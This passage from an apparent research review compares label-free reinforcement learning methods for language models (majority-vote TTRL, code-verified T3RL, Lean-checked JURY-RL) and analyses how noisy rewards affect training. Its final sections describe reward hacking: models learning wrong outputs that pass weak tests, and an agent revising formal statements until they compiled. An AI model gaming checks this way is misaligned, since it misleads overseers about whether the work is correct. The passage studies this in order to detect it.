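Other repetitions of TTRL were more favourable. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four models on four mathematics benchmarks, and TTRL raised every model's average accuracy by 8 to 19 points. Their own method gives more weight to confident answers and uses separate labels for subgroups of the samples. It added another 2 to 4 points on average, though it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500.

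Even a successful run can leave a model with little variety in its answers. When Shen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on AMC problems with majority-vote rewards, its single-answer accuracy rose from 12.4% to 49.5%. With 32 samples per problem, it produced at least one correct answer for only 50% of the problems, so further sampling could hardly help. Training with the correct labels raised single-answer accuracy to 88.2%.

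Some methods reward only strong majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) does this because weak majorities can amplify noise, and adds negative labels to discourage unlikely answers. This reduces errors from close votes, but a strong wrong majority is still rewarded. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues also found limits to rewards based on a model's own outputs, but still consider them useful for training on small test sets. They propose using the number of updates before collapse to estimate how well a model will respond to reinforcement learning.

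### When wrong labels cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why votes can work so well despite their errors. Each update adds together the changes from all the problems in a batch and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. They found that with batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own rewards accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

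The earlier table exaggerates the effect of one wrong label because it treats each problem in isolation. The combined effect of errors from different problems depends on whether they push the model in the same direction. If 100 errors of equal size point in unrelated directions, their total is typically about ten times as large as one error, compared with 100 times if they all point the same way. Correct rewards share a direction because skills that help with one problem often help with others, so in a large enough batch they outweigh errors that point in unrelated directions.

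Suppose a program reverses each correct reward at random with probability 0.3. A right answer then gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and a wrong answer gets it with probability 0.3. The average reward gap between right and wrong answers falls from 1 to 0.4, so the expected update is 40% as large as with correct rewards but points in the same direction.

Wilson and colleagues compared random errors with errors that follow a rule, which reversed the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the estimated cosine between each expected update and the one from correct labels. A cosine of 1 means the updates have the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and −1 means opposite ones.

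| Approximate share of rewards reversed | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Sampling error can push an estimated cosine above 1, although the true value cannot exceed 1. The result for random errors at 30% was too noisy for a confidence interval. Still, random errors left the update's direction intact, while a similar number of errors that followed a common rule turned the update slightly against the correct one.

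Majority-vote errors behaved like random errors. On the same answers, the vote gave the wrong reward 7.5% of the time, and its cosine was 0.997. Across five models, the estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the full update still improved the expected result on 82% of them.

Training with votes and training with correct labels produced different models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B both ways for 20 updates, using the same problems. On MATH-500, single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with correct labels. The accuracy of a vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, and to 84.5% with correct labels. Vote training therefore mostly made a single answer nearly as accurate as a vote had been before training.

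Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap, so batch size did not explain the difference. This may be partly because the errors did not cancel completely from one update to the next. Over nine updates, they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have.

These results are compatible with the collapse on DAPO. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 updates with 256 problems in each, while Shafayat and colleagues used only 16 problems per update and saw the decline after hundreds of updates. A larger batch would not cancel the error of giving the same answer to every problem, because all the problems share it. Even the short run showed an early sign of trouble, as the gap between the share of answers that earned the vote reward and the share that were correct grew from 9 to 15 points. With correct labels, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points.

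Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels from the original model stabilised training with little downside. Wilson and colleagues, however, found such labels nearly as accurate as fresh votes but much less useful for updating the model. A developer may therefore have to choose between faster learning and protection from collapse.

### Extra votes for answers that code confirms

An external check can correct some wrong labels before they affect training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) introduces T3RL, which adds code execution to TTRL.

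1. A small verifier model turns each sampled solution into a short Python program.
2. A computer runs the program. If its output matches the solution's final answer, the solution counts as confirmed.
3. Each confirmed solution gets several votes and each unconfirmed one gets a single vote. The answer with the most votes becomes the label.

Counting each confirmed solution as five votes worked best. Suppose 12 of 20 solutions give the answer 124 and six give 125, and the code confirms two of the solutions for 124 and five of those for 125. An ordinary vote would pick 124, but the weighted vote gives 124 a total of 10 + 2 × 5 = 20 and 125 a total of 1 + 5 × 5 = 26, so 125 becomes the label.

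| Model | AIME 2024, before | TTRL | T3RL | MATH-500, TTRL | T3RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.0% | 13.3% | 17.1% | 61.6% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 36.4% | 40.0% | 88.4% | 89.5% |

T3RL beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons across models and benchmarks, though many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The gain on AIME from 15.8% to 20.8% amounts to one or two more correct answers out of 30.

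Running the code accounted for about half of that gain. Accuracy was 18.3% when the verifier judged the solutions without running anything. The verifier scored only 1.7% on AIME by itself, so it is very unlikely to have supplied the answers.

Confirmation was weak evidence in these tests, since only 25% to 39% of confirmed solutions were correct, depending on the model being trained. This helps explain why giving confirmed solutions extra votes was more reliable than discarding every unconfirmed one. If only one solution out of 20 is confirmed, and by mistake, a strict filter makes its answer the label. If that solution gets five votes instead, its answer still loses to any answer that six other solutions share.

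The timing of tool use also mattered. Letting the model run code while it solved the problems, and then voting on the results, could lower accuracy. Liao and colleagues think this combined errors in using the tool with errors in reasoning. T3RL runs the code only after the solution is finished.

T3RL helped much more on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Its verifier translated each solution into logical constraints, and a solver checked whether they were consistent. A small Qwen model solved 52.1% of the puzzles before training, 48.6% after TTRL, which uses majority voting, and 78.5% after T3RL.

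The same weighted vote can also help without training. With a vote over 16 solutions per problem, the original Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME, the same as the T3RL-trained model, but used 59 times as many tokens per question. On MATH-500, the trained model scored 74.6%, compared with 65.5% for the original model with voting.

### When the vote proposes and a proof decides

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote only to select which answer to check. The model answers each problem eight times, and the system tries to prove in Lean that the most frequent answer is correct. If it succeeds, the solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Checking only one answer per problem reduces the computation needed.

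A proof attempt can fail even when the answer is correct, because the system may have mistranslated the problem or missed a proof. When an attempt fails, JURY-RL uses a fallback reward that compares the minority answers with each other. It raises the reward for those that other minority answers support and lowers it for the rest. The majority answer gets a small penalty, and the rewards add up to zero.

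For example, suppose four of the eight solutions answer A, two answer B, one answers C and one answers D, and Lean finds no proof of A. With the published settings, each solution that answers B gets a reward of +0.086, those that answer C or D get −0.081, and each that answers A gets −0.0025. The fallback is in effect a second vote among the minority answers. It favours B without evidence that B is correct, but it avoids rewarding A and still gives the model something to learn from.

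Chen and colleagues tested other fallbacks on three models. The table gives average scores across nine benchmarks covering mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote, no proof | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, or JURY-RL's fallback | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
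| Proof, or zero for every answer | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, or reward a random answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| Proof, or reward the majority | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

JURY-RL did about as well as training with correct labels. Giving zero reward to every unproved answer was fairly safe, but the model learned nothing from problems without a proved answer because all their advantages were zero.

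Rewarding the majority answer when Lean finds no proof gave the lowest averages on both Qwen models, and both then scored 0% on AIME 2024. Chen and colleagues conclude that this fallback speeds up collapse. But by their own definition, it should be identical to an ordinary majority-vote reward, because the majority answer gets the reward whether or not Lean finds a proof. The differences between the two rewards' results, up to 7 points, must come from something else, such as chance variation between runs or a detail of the set-up. This suggests that one run is a poor guide to how badly training on majority votes will fail.

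### Training against an imperfect check

Lean checks proofs exactly, but JURY-RL's proof system can still accept a wrong answer, because the formal statement that was proved may not match the original problem. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were correct, and it accepted 88.0% of all correct answers. When a language model judged the answers instead, it accepted more of the correct ones (96.1%), but a smaller share of the answers it accepted were correct (75.9%).

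Training a model against a check makes the outputs it accepts more common, including the wrong ones. Suppose a model writes correct programs 20% of the time, wrong programs that pass the tests 5% of the time, and programs that fail 75% of the time. If training makes every passing program more likely by the same factor until nothing fails, the model will write correct programs 80% of the time and wrong programs that pass 20% of the time. The pass rate rises from 25% to 100% and accuracy improves, but wrong programs that pass become four times as common.

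The 80% precision ceiling from the acceptance formula assumes that training favours all passing programs equally. If a wrong approach is easier to learn than a correct one, or passes on many problems, its share can grow further. Gaps in a test suite may well have this effect when the tests miss the same kind of mistake in task after task, much as the length rule did more damage than random errors.

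Developers' test suites have gaps large enough for this to matter. Stronger tests later rejected roughly one in five of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's original tests. If the original tests had supplied the reward, all of those patches would have earned it. An agent can also exploit such gaps without training, by retrying until its output passes, as one did when it revised its formal statements until they compiled.

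Learned checks can favour one kind of answer across many problems. Wilson and colleagues tested a reward model, a model trained to score answers. The training update it produced had a cosine of 0.982 with the correct update. The deviation was small, but unlike the errors of a majority vote, it remained after they accounted for batch size. Rewarding length alone produced an update with a cosine of −0.415, which pushed the model away from correct answers.

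In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model trained on a language-model judge's verdicts also did worse than one trained with correct labels. For Qwen2.5-7B, average single-answer accuracy in mathematics was 44.1% with the judge and 46.6% with correct labels. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among several samples was 54.0% with the judge and 62.5% with correct labels. This fits the idea that training reinforced the judge's mistakes, but does not prove it, because the judge's error rates were measured on a fixed set of answers rather than throughout training.

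A checker can improve if its training focuses on cases where votes fail. Shen and colleagues trained a checker on labelled problems, giving extra weight to wrong majority answers and correct minority answers, then used it to correct rewards on other problems. The checker examines the most frequent answer and, if it rejects that, the second most frequent. If it accepts neither, no answer gets a reward.

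This preparation cut the share of wrong answers that the checker accepted from 52.1% to 18.4%, measured on answers from a model trained with majority-vote rewards. In one training run, the prepared checker reduced rewards for wrong answers by 73.1% compared with voting, but it also withheld more rewards from correct answers. Accuracy after training was higher than with TTRL in all nine combinations of models and problems.

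The remaining false accepts can still increase, and the reward won't show this because they are scored as successes. Developers can detect it by measuring accuracy with a separate check not used in training, as Shafayat and colleagues did with their small labelled set. If the reward keeps rising while the separate score falls, further training is making the model better at earning the reward but worse at the task.
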